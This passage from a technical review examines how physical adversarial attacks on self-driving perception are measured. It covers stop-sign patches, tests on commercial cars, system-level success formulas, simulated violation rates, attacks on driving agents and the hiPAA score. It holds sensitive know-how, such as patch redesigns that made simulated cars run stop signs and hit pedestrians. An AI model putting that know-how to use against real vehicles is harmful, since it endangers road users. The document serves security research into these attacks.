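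Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But such an attack would usually succeed in one or two of the three runs, and none of the 30 combinations did. The outcome therefore appears to depend almost entirely on the car, the sign and the printed pattern. This makes the 90 runs closer to 30 observations than to 90, and those 30 cover only five pairs of car and sign.

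### Rebuilding attacks without the original code

An attack could also fail on a car because the researchers had copied it poorly. Wang's team had to reconstruct attacks whose designers had never released their code, so it printed its versions and tested them outdoors on academic models, at distances of up to 30 metres.

The copies hid the stop sign in 57% of frames for RP2, 87% for SIB and 48% for FTE when tested against the detectors that the original papers had attacked with full access. The team considered these rates similar to the published ones. For RP2, Eykholt and colleagues reported 63.5% for their stickers outdoors, over a shorter range of distances.

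The copies match the originals less well on unseen models:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Transfer rate of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% |

Results for individual attacks differ widely from the originals, although Wang and colleagues describe the averages as very similar. The copy of RP2 did more than twice as well as the original, and the copy of FTE did less than half as well. Part of the difference must come from the choice of target detectors, since the team averaged over six newer or different ones, including YOLOv8, DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN. Even so, FTE may have failed on the cars partly because the copy was weak, which is a poor explanation for RP2's failures.

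### Signs that a car remembers

The researchers unexpectedly found that some of the cars remember a sign after it is hidden, which may explain many of the failures. They showed each car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign.

Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until the sign no longer requires a response, for instance because the car has driven past it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. It differs from the smoothing many vision systems apply over a few frames because the memory ends at a place on the road rather than after a set time. This helps in ordinary traffic, where a lorry can block the view of a sign the car has already detected.

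A hiding attack is harder against a car that remembers the signs it detects, because a single detection during the approach defeats the attack. An appearing attack is easier, because the car needs to detect the nonexistent sign only once.

The team illustrates this with an approach divided into two halves. The attack works in every frame of one half and in no frame of the other, so its per-frame success rate is 50%. Over the whole approach, a hiding attack has a 0% success rate, because the car detects the real sign in the half where the attack doesn't work and remembers it. An appearing attack has a 100% success rate, because the car detects the false sign in the half where the attack works and remembers that.

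### A score for the whole approach

Few laboratories can afford a fleet of test cars, and researchers cannot see why an attack on a closed system failed. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two formulas for estimating an attack's success over a car's whole approach to a sign, using the per-frame rates that researchers already measure.

Let $d$ be the distance from which the model detects the clean sign, $v$ the speed of the car, and $t$ the shortest detection that makes the car remember a sign. The car covers a distance of $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains $m=d/(vt)$ moments at which it could store the sign. Researchers usually divide the approach into $n$ equal ranges, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres, and each range contains $m/n$ of these moments. If $f^i_{HA}$ and $f^i_{AA}$ are the per-frame success rates of a hiding and an appearing attack in range $i$, then

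$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^i_{HA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^i_{AA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA is the probability that the hiding attack works at every moment. SysAA is the probability that the appearing attack works at one or more moments. When a moment spans two ranges, the team averages the rates for those ranges.

With the same success rate at every moment, the formulas reduce to $x^m$ for hiding and $1-(1-x)^m$ for appearing:

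| Success at each moment | Hiding, 2 moments | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 10 moments | Appearing, 2 moments | Appearing, 5 moments | Appearing, 10 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment succeeds in about 35% of approaches, while an appearing attack with a 10% chance succeeds in about 65%. A per-frame score would rate the hiding attack much higher.

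If the success rate at each moment is the same for both, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because an attack that works at every moment of an approach also works at least once. In the team's experiments, the cars could store a sign within one second. A driver at normal speed has a sign in view for at least two to five seconds, so the researchers use two to five moments as a realistic minimum. The gap between the two scores reaches 50 percentage points with two moments and 93.8 points with five. These are the largest possible gaps for each number of moments, not lower limits as the paper presents them, and they occur when the rate at each moment is exactly 50%. At a rate of 90%, the gap with five moments is 41 points.

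### Published claims under the new scores

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of their printed stop-sign attacks with the new formulas. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 values of $t$, from 0.05 seconds to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
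| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The researchers conclude that it may not be appropriate to call these attacks effective against a whole sign recognition system, even when the attacker knows the model. The SysHA score depends heavily on the distance range where an attack is weakest. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% at 15 to 20 metres, where the car is almost certain to store the sign. SIB hid the sign in at least 57% of frames in every range, so it kept about half of its score.

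RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores on unseen models than on the models they were designed for, even though their per-frame rates are lower on the unseen models. This is probably because each transfer score averages six detectors. If one detector misses the sign at nearly every distance and the other five detect it at some distance, the average is around 15%, although no single detector scores close to that. This explanation would also be consistent with the results on commercial cars, where attacks either always worked or never did.

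The new system-level scores, which cover a whole approach, reverse the paper's comparison of SIB's two attacks. In the white-box tests, the hiding attack succeeded in 87.1% of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1%, but their system-level scores are 45.1% and 87.6%. On unseen models, the hiding attack scores 38.9% per frame and 12.4% at system level, while the appearing attack scores 31.7% and 64.2%.

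One published improvement also makes little difference to SysAA. The SIB paper introduced a poster design with separate patterns for near and far views, to make an appearing attack work over a greater range. When Wang's team added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the average per-frame rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked in every frame at 5 to 10 metres and one detection is enough. The extra range could still matter if it makes a car react earlier, which SysAA doesn't measure.

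Wang and colleagues do not argue for dropping per-frame rates. Their formulas need those rates as inputs, broken down by distance.

### How much the formulas depend on their assumptions

SysHA is very sensitive to $t$, which the team bounded but didn't measure exactly. For a car at 30 mph, SIB's white-box rates give a score of about 70% if the car needs one second to store a sign, about 50% if it needs half a second, and about 3% if it needs a tenth of a second. The published 45.1% is an average over the possible values of $t$. It is useful for comparing attacks, but it predicts the success rate on a particular car only if that car's $t$ is near the middle of the range.

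Both formulas also treat the moments as independent, but the print, the light and the detector stay the same within one approach, so a patch that fools the car at one moment is more likely to fool it at the next. In the extreme case, the attack either works throughout an approach or not at all. A hiding attack with a 90% rate would then succeed in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and an appearing attack with a 10% rate would succeed in 10% instead of 65%. Real attacks fall between independence and this extreme, so SysHA probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed and SysAA probably overstates how often appearing attacks do. Using separate rates for each range accounts for distance but not for the conditions that stay the same throughout an approach.

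Under a third assumption, SysHA counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point, even just in front of the stop line. SIB's white-box attack hid the sign in more than 99% of frames from 15 to 30 metres away, and nearly all of its failures came within the last 15 metres. Tsuruoka and colleagues dismiss similar close-range failures of their own attack, arguing that a car less than 15 metres from a stop sign should already have decided whether to stop. If only the frames beyond 15 metres counted, SIB's score would be above 90% for any plausible $t$. Whether 45% or 90% describes the attack better depends on the car's speed and brakes, which enter either formula only through the number of moments.

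Memory also cannot explain every failure on the commercial cars. The fourth car showed no memory effect and was tested with at least six combinations of attack and surrogate. Only two combinations succeeded in the whole study, so at least four failed on this car. Its model may have been too different from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to transfer. On unseen academic models, the average SysHA of 12.6% is closer to the 6.67% on the cars than the per-frame figure of 39.1%, which fits the team's view that memory may be a major factor. But with only five pairs of car and sign, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

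The low speed is another reason for caution about the 6.67%. A car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, and just over two seconds at 30 mph. At the lower speed, it therefore has about six times as many chances to detect and store the sign. By the team's formula, with a storage time of one second, a hiding attack that works at 90% of moments would succeed in 79% of approaches at 30 mph and 24% at 5 mph. The test was therefore unusually hard for hiding attacks, and the same attacks might do better in normal traffic. Higher speeds could also weaken the attacks, for instance if motion blur destroys the pattern.

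All the runs took place in bright sun, so the results don't cover dusk, rain or headlights. Because the cars are anonymous, nobody else can repeat a particular result or check whether a later software update has changed it.

### Later tests on cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their finding about appearing attacks rested on the memory experiment, the formulas and academic models. UC Irvine (2025) nevertheless emphasised that finding when it announced the study that March. It warned of vehicles that see "nonexistent roadside commands" and quoted Wang as saying that memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected", but did not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed.

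A direct test followed in November 2025 from a team that included two of the same researchers. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested its appearing attacks on cars from two leading brands. The team showed one car a false 5 km/h speed limit sign, and the other car both that sign and a false "Children Crossing" sign, placed straight ahead and to the side of the road. They drove past ten times in each arrangement while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

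A car that stored the false sign on the first run could display it on the next nine without detecting anything. To prevent this, the team moved the car away from the site after each run and checked that its memory was clear, following a procedure from Wang and colleagues. The 97% result is the best evidence so far that appearing attacks can work reliably on commercial cars. It doesn't show how much memory contributed, because the attack also had a high per-frame rate in daylight (98% for the speed limit sign on a sunny day).

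At night, the stop-sign version worked in only 47.8% of frames. The paper argues that this can still mean 100% system-level success, because a car would remember the first detection. If the attack had five independent chances to work at that rate, SysAA would be 96%, so the argument is reasonable for a car that remembers signs. The team did not test it, because its runs with commercial cars were on a sunny afternoon and one of the two cars could not read stop signs.

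Hiding attacks have also done better since the 2025 study. Tsuruoka and colleagues used patches of retroreflective material, which reflects headlight beams back towards the car, so the patch changes how the sign looks mainly at night and to the approaching vehicle. They identified their test cars as a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note, and drove each one towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times with the patch and 20 times without. The cars display a sign only after passing it, so each run gave one result.

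| Car | Recognised the clean sign | Recognised the patched sign | Published ASR | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Nissan e-Note | 90% | 25% | 75% | 72% |

The published rates count every miss of the patched sign as a success. The last column uses PADetBench's relative drop instead, which changes the results little because both cars rarely missed the clean sign. With twenty runs and a clean baseline, these figures are more reliable than those from three runs per combination, but they cover only one sign at 5 km/h.

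The patches had succeeded in more than 93% of frames against academic models in a moving car, from beyond 35 metres and at the same speed. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the rates were lower on the commercial systems because those systems remember signs. They describe this memory as very brief, which conflicts with the 60 seconds that Wang and colleagues measured, and they did not test whether their two cars have it.

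If the two cars do remember signs, their results are hard to explain by treating each chance of detection as independent. At 5 km/h, a car takes 36 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. With one chance of detection per second, a hiding attack would need a nearly 99% probability of working at each chance to succeed in 60% of runs. More plausibly, whether the patch works depends largely on something that stays fixed for a whole run, such as the exact line the car takes or the angle of its headlights. Repeating the one-second test on a Yaris and an e-Note would show whether memory affects the results.

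## Driving outcomes as the measure of success

Outcome measures count what a vehicle does, such as how often it crosses a stop line, leaves its lane or hits a pedestrian. An attack can score well on single images and still have no effect on these outcomes, because several other programs process a detection before the car brakes. In the tests on commercial cars, researchers recorded which sign the car displayed, but not whether it would have stopped.

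### Why a car can stop for a sign it keeps missing

A typical self-driving system works in stages. A detector finds objects in each frame, and a tracker links the detections across frames. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

The tracker filters out brief detection errors by following an object only after $H$ consecutive detections and dropping it only after $R$ consecutive misses. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses $H=4$ and $R=6$, while one published tracker uses $H=4$ and $R=40$. Suppose a car is already tracking a sign when a patch starts hiding it in 90% of frames, each independent of the others. The chance of missing the sign in all of the next six frames is 53%, but the chance of missing it in all of the next 40 is only 1.5%. If the patch hides the sign in half of the frames, the chance of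 six misses in a row is below 2%. Commercial cars that keep a sign in memory until they pass it are even harder to fool this way.

Distance matters too. A car at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With hard braking of 6 m/s², $d$ is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. To make the car miss its stop, a hiding attack has to work between this distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

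### Five attacks and no missed stops

The 2023 study *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* by Wang and colleagues measured how attacks affect driving. It tested RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks from the commercial-car tests, in five pairings with four detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

Wang and colleagues first printed full-size stop signs and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres, with at least 400 frames in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a virtual car towards a stop sign in a simulator. Software deleted the sign from the car's detections as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign at that distance, rather than showing the car a patch. A tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers then used the resulting detections to drive the car. Wang and colleagues call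 this surrounding set-up the system model, which covers the driving software, the car's physical properties (such as its braking) and the scenario, including the car's speed and the sign's position.

Their outcome measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line:

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{N_{\text{violation}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The team made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The patches made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaging 45% over the five pairings. The violation rate was 0% for all five.

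The researchers then redesigned some of the patches for the distances at which a detection could still make the car stop, an approach they call SysAdv. The next table shows how often YOLOv5 detected the stop sign in each version:

| Distance | Clean sign | Original FTE patch | SysAdv version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
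| 20–25 m | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 25–30 m | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original patch has an average success rate of 41%, but nearly all of its successes occur beyond 25 metres. A car at 35 mph can wait until it is about 20 metres from the sign to brake, and by then the detector found the patched sign in most frames. The SysAdv version hid the sign until the car was almost too close to stop.

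These are the scores for the three pairings that the team redesigned:

| | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, SysAdv | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 0% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The share of missed frames rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while the violation rate rose from zero to as much as 100%. The violation rate for the patch on YOLOv5 also rose from zero to 100% when the car drove 10 mph faster. At 25 mph the car could still stop from about 10 metres, and the detector found the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. A further change to the design raised the violation rate at 25 mph to 10%.

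The dashes mark speeds that the team excluded because the car sometimes ran even the clean sign. With YOLOv2, which detected clean signs only within 20 metres, the car could not stop reliably from 30 mph. The 0% for RP2, which had the highest per-frame score, therefore seems to come only from the 25 mph runs.

### How far the zero violation rate holds

Ten runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, although the attacks tested at several speeds had more runs. One of the five pairings, SIB on Faster R-CNN, barely worked as an attack because it hid the sign only from more than 40 metres away.

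The simulation may also have underestimated the attack's effect on the car, because it deleted the sign from randomly selected frames. In real video, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, and a tracker drops a sign after a long run of them.

The zero violation rate also depends on hard braking. When Wang and colleagues reduced the braking from 6.0 to 3.4 m/s², the car committed violations in 20% to 50% of runs with the original FTE patch at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. They give no violation rate for a clean sign under the gentler braking, so some of those violations might have happened without the patch.

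The result does not extend to pedestrians either. The team added the pattern of a published adversarial T-shirt to real video and measured how often the simulated car hit the wearer. Across three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the wearer in 47% of runs with the original shirt and 82% with the SysAdv version. There is no comparable rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how much of the 47% was due to the shirt.

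The T-shirt results also include the clearest example of two attacks with similar per-frame scores but very different harm. Averaged over the nine distance ranges, the original shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 53% of frames and the SysAdv version in 56%, but the collision rates were 23% and 80%. The SysAdv shirt hid its wearer much more often between 10 and 20 metres, the range that decided whether the car could stop, and less often beyond 35 metres and at very close range.

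### Driving agents that overrule their own vision models

Wang's team studied one driving system that it had assembled from parts. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, a November 2025 paper from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, covers attacks on complete driving agents that other researchers had built. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which programs drive set routes in the simulator. The group left the agents' code unchanged and put large patches on the road surface. One attack was meant to stop the car, and the other to steer it out of its lane or past a turn.

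The stopping attack worked on all three agents, so none completed its route. For TCP, the group also tested two controls, a patch of random noise and a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting, and neither stopped the car.

The steering attack initially failed every time, even though the patches changed the direction the vision models chose. Both agents, TCP and NEAT, compare that direction with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS if the two differ too much. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the model's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. With the GPS rules switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still turned correctly, probably because its controller damped the false command. For TCP, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

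The group reports no steering results for Rails, the only one of the three agents that doesn't use GPS points. The experiment therefore shows that GPS rules can block a steering attack, but not how an agent without those rules would respond. It covers only one straight road and one turn.

### What a driving score adds up

The Carnegie Mellon group reported failed routes and lane infractions. The competition also has a single driving score, which Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used to measure attacks:

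$$DS=R\times P,\qquad P=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for each one. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores $100\times0.6^2$, or 36.

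Sahu and colleagues found that attacks lowered two agents' driving scores by up to 99%. They simulated camera blur, electromagnetic interference and false objects added to image files, not printed patches, and they used a single 1,130-metre route.

The driving score is a questionable measure of harm. A car that stops safely halfway along its route scores 50, and so does a car that finishes the route after hitting a pedestrian. An attack that makes a car run one stop sign, with no other consequence, gives a score of 80. A patch that halts the car gives a score of 10 if it takes effect a tenth of the way along the route, but 90 if it does so near the end. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly avoids this problem by reporting the types of failure alongside route completion, which distinguishes a car that freezes from one that drives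 off the road.

### Small vehicles on a track

Simulators leave out the delays and mechanical faults of real hardware. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) describes tests on small camera-guided robots that follow a road at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, with ten runs per attack.

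Only one of the attacks was physical, a projector that cast false lane lines onto the track. The others altered the images, the commands or the timing inside the robot's software. The main score was steering deviation, the absolute difference between the steering command under attack and the average command in normal driving. It was 0.27 with the projected lines and 0.02 without an attack. A simple digital attack on the camera images also scored 0.27, but it required access to the robot's software.

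Steering deviation is closer to a driving outcome than a detection score is, but it doesn't measure the outcome itself. A robot that swerves left and right around its path can have the same average deviation as one that drifts steadily off the track. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure lane departures, collisions or recovery.

### How errors spread through a vehicle

Attacks across the wider literature face the same kinds of limits. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They graphed the steps of each attack from the first sensor error to a physical effect and noted what each step requires. For example, a false obstacle makes a car brake hard only if it appears close to the car's path and persists over several frames. Misread signs cause harm only in particular scenarios.

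Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An object that vanishes from the camera image may still show up in the lidar data. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found a similar gap in research on defences. In 16 of 48 studies, researchers proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often without evidence that the combination would stop the attack.

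Simplified test systems can also mislead. One published attack makes a car brake for a parked vehicle by disturbing the software that predicts how other vehicles will move. According to the 2025 review, Apollo would make no prediction for a stationary vehicle, so the attack would have no prediction to disturb.

Later stages of the driving system can also make a detection error worse. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, the review team changed a detector's label for a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started again, which left too little data to predict the car's movement. A score that counted only missing boxes would have shown no failure, because the detector still reported an object. The team inserted the wrong labels directly, so the demonstration doesn't show that a printed patch could produce them.

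### The case for outcome measures and against them

Outcome measures are the only scores covered here that measure harm directly, and they can reveal when an attack that counts as a success has no effect on driving safety. In *Off the Rails*, a 2026 study of attacks on driving planners, a patch of random texture had a 100% attack success rate (ASR) against one planner on a recorded drive, but the collision rate did not change. *Off the Rails* takes this as evidence that arbitrary patterns are not enough. Outcome measures also allow comparisons between attacks that share no model-level score, such as a patch that hides a sign and a projector that makes a lane appear to bend.

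The main objection is that a driving outcome applies only to the vehicle and scenario tested. Changing the speed by 10 mph or the braking by a few metres per second squared could reverse Wang's results. Scores also tend to cluster at 0% and 100%. All five original stop-sign attacks scored 0%, so the violation rate could not rank them, although some were much closer to working than others.

A safe planner can also hide a weak vision model. The patch made TCP's model choose the wrong direction, but a score based on lane departures would have rated the model as highly as one that ignored the patch. The weakness reappeared when the researchers switched off the GPS rules, and it could reappear in another product that used the vision model without them.

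Counting collisions can miss a successful attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that diverts a car to a destination the attacker chooses while its driving looks normal. The count can also include collisions that the attack did not cause. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which concerns false messages between vehicles, counts crashes as "attack-associated" if an affected command was active at the time, and warns that the association does not prove causation. Repeating the same drive without the attack would show whether the car crashes anyway.

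When a car has a human driver, the outcome also depends on the driver. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform that links CARLA to real vehicles, including five commercial models. It proposes comparing how often drivers take over but does not report any takeover rates.

Wang and colleagues published detection rates for each distance alongside the driving outcome, which makes their results less dependent on one vehicle. Another team can put the same rates into a simulation with different brakes, speeds or tracker settings without printing a new sign.

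## hiPAA and the attempt at one combined score

Naturalness ratings, transfer rates and violation rates each measure one quality of an attack. They don't show which of two attacks is better overall when one is harder to notice and the other works more often. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described effectiveness, stealth and robustness as a "trilemma", but had no score that combined them. The November 2024 version of their survey added one, the hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack (hiPAA). It is a weighted sum of six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

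$$\text{hiPAA}=0.3\,E+0.2\,R+0.2\,S+0.1\,A+0.1\,P+0.1\,C$$

Here $E$ is effectiveness, $R$ robustness, $S$ stealth, $A$ aesthetics, $P$ practicability and $C$ economics. A high $C$ means the attack is cheap. The team sorted the six parts into three tiers of importance and gave each tier its own weight.

### Where the six numbers come from

Effectiveness is the same relative drop as in PADetBench, applied to accuracy: $E=1-\text{Acc}'/\text{Acc}$, where $\text{Acc}'$ is the accuracy under attack. Wei and colleagues took these accuracies from the original papers instead of rerunning the attacks. For example, one attack targeted a model that recognises the same person across several cameras. A printed pattern worn on the chest cut the model's accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%, so the attack's effectiveness is $1-27.1/87.9$, or 0.69.

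Thirty adults supplied the scores for stealth, aesthetics and practicability. After a briefing on physical attacks, they rated every attack on each quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Aesthetics means how socially acceptable the attack looks, which matters most for clothing. Practicability means how easy the attack is to carry out. The survey compared about 85 attacks, so each person had to give roughly 250 ratings.

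Dividing the ratings by 5 puts them on the same scale as effectiveness, but the lowest possible rating then counts as 0.2 instead of 0. Going from the worst stealth rating to the best therefore adds only 0.16 to the total, while going from no effect to complete success adds 0.30.

Stealth and aesthetics also overlap. The two scores are within 0.05 of each other for 14 of the survey's 24 attacks on general image classifiers, so for many attacks hiPAA counts much the same judgment twice. The scores differ more for some attacks on thermal cameras, such as an infrared patch that scored 1.00 for stealth and 0.25 for aesthetics.

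The ratings also depend on which pictures people see. AdvCam scored 0.88 for stealth in the survey, or 4.4 out of 5, but cars painted with AdvCam patterns averaged less than 2.77 out of 5 for naturalness in the PAN study.

Practicability is harder to judge from a description. The raters gave 0.85 to ACS, an attack that puts translucent stickers on the camera lens, and 0.61 to AdvPatch, the printed patch by Brown and colleagues, even though ACS requires access to the victim's camera and anyone can put a printed sheet next to an object. DAC, a camouflage for people, has a practicability score of 0.00, which is impossible on the survey's own scale because the minimum is 0.20.

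The team scored economics using the costs given in the original papers, or its own estimates where a paper gave none. Of the 24 attacks on general classifiers, 22 score 0.85 or more on economics, so it adds nearly the same amount to almost every total.

### Equal totals for very different attacks

AdvPatch and ACS both have a hiPAA of 0.66, for nearly opposite reasons:

| Part | Weight | AdvPatch, score | AdvPatch, points | ACS, score | ACS, points |
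|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.49 | 0.147 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.134 | 0.33 | 0.066 |
| Stealth | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.88 | 0.176 |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| Practicability | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.061 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Economics | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.663 | | 0.660 |

AdvPatch destroys the classifier's accuracy, but people notice it easily. ACS is hard to notice but removes only about half of the accuracy. An attacker who needs a reliable error for a few seconds would choose AdvPatch, and one whose attack has to stay in place for a month would probably choose ACS.

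The tie depends on the weights. If stealth counts for 0.3 and effectiveness for 0.2, instead of the reverse, AdvPatch falls to 0.59 and ACS rises to 0.70. ACS then moves from about 16th to 10th among the 24 attacks, and the 3D-printed objects of Athalye and colleagues drop from third to sixth, while the top two attacks keep their places.

### Robustness as a count of conditions

The robustness score has a more serious fault, which changing the weights would not fix. It is based on six factors: a change of model, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. The scoring form has the instruction "Tick the variables that are considered", and each tick adds one sixth to the score. The score therefore measures how many factors the researchers considered, rather than how well the attack withstood them.

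Suppose one team tests a patch under all six factors and finds that it fails in most of the new conditions. Another team tests only distance and angle, and its patch works throughout. The first patch scores 1.00 for robustness and the second 0.33, so the first patch's total is 0.13 higher. The second patch would need an effectiveness score 0.44 higher to match the first patch's total.

ShapeShifter has a robustness score of 1.00 and an effectiveness score of 0.93, yet its stop sign barely affected Faster R-CNN in PADetBench. That test used a different copy of the detector, but a full robustness score should mean, among other things, that an attack still works when the model changes.

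Transferability has only that one tick, so it can add at most 0.033 to the total, a third of what aesthetics can add. An attack that works on one extra model gets the same transferability score as one that works on fifty. T-SEA, which was designed specifically to transfer between person detectors, scores 0.67 for robustness, the same as several attacks that weren't.

Counting conditions is practical because a reviewer can do it from the published papers, even when one paper reports success by angle and another reports a single average. It also rewards teams for testing more conditions. But the count measures how thoroughly an attack was tested, so a reader who takes it as a measure of robustness will sometimes choose the weaker attack.

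### Which attacks lead

The survey ranks attacks separately by task. These are the leaders in its main comparisons, with two attacks tied in the first:

| Task | Attack | Effectiveness | Robustness | Stealth | Aesthetics | Practicability | Economics | hiPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General classification | AdvACO+ | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| General classification | ViewFool | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
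| Person detection | AdvCaT | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Traffic sign detection | AdvMarkings | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Face recognition | AdvEyeglass+ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Other tasks | OAP | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

AdvACO+ is a patch aimed at automatic shop checkouts. ViewFool searches for camera angles from which a classifier misreads an ordinary object, so it needs no pattern. AdvCaT is clothing with a camouflage print, AdvEyeglass+ is a printed pair of glasses frames, and OAP is a patch that misleads models that estimate distance.

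AdvMarkings has the highest score in the survey. Its small marks on the road made Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. It attacks lane detection, although the survey groups lane lines with traffic signs. Its effectiveness score is 1.00, barely above the 0.99 of SLAP, a projected pattern that made two detectors misread a stop sign. Because effectiveness measures only a fall in accuracy, an attack's hiPAA score doesn't increase if it also changes what the car does.

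AdvMarkings would rank at or above four of the other nine attacks in its group whatever the weights, because it scores at least as high as they do on all six parts. The lead in general classification is much less secure, since the top four attacks there are within 0.012 of one another. If the raters typically differed from their average by one point on the five-point scale, the choice of which 30 people to ask would alone introduce an error of about 0.01 in each total.

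For attacks on vehicle detectors, the survey charts the six parts separately and gives no total. DTA would score highest under the formula with 0.70, just ahead of FCA with 0.69 and CAC with 0.68. None of the seven vehicle attacks scores above 0.4 for stealth. Wei and colleagues explain that a car is large and usually one colour, so people easily notice any change to it.

### The case for a single number

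Wei and colleagues wanted a score that would be fair to attacks with different goals. Earlier efforts, including REAP and the PAN ratings, had each covered one quality and one kind of task. They also saw no steady improvement in attacks on classifiers over the years, and partly blamed the lack of a comprehensive way to evaluate them. They argued that an attacker in the real world often needs to do well on all six qualities.

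This is a good argument for measuring six things, but adding them up requires a separate argument. The survey's example of a neglected quality is CPAttack, which scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.17 for robustness. Its total of 0.57 doesn't show that imbalance. A single number is useful for making a choice, such as which ten attacks to reproduce on a limited budget. That choice involves weighting the qualities anyway, and a formula at least makes the weights explicit.

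The survey acknowledges that no fixed set of weights suits every purpose. Effectiveness may matter most in a laboratory, while stealth and cost may be critical in the real world. It suggests that future versions adjust the weights to the situation or the user's priorities.

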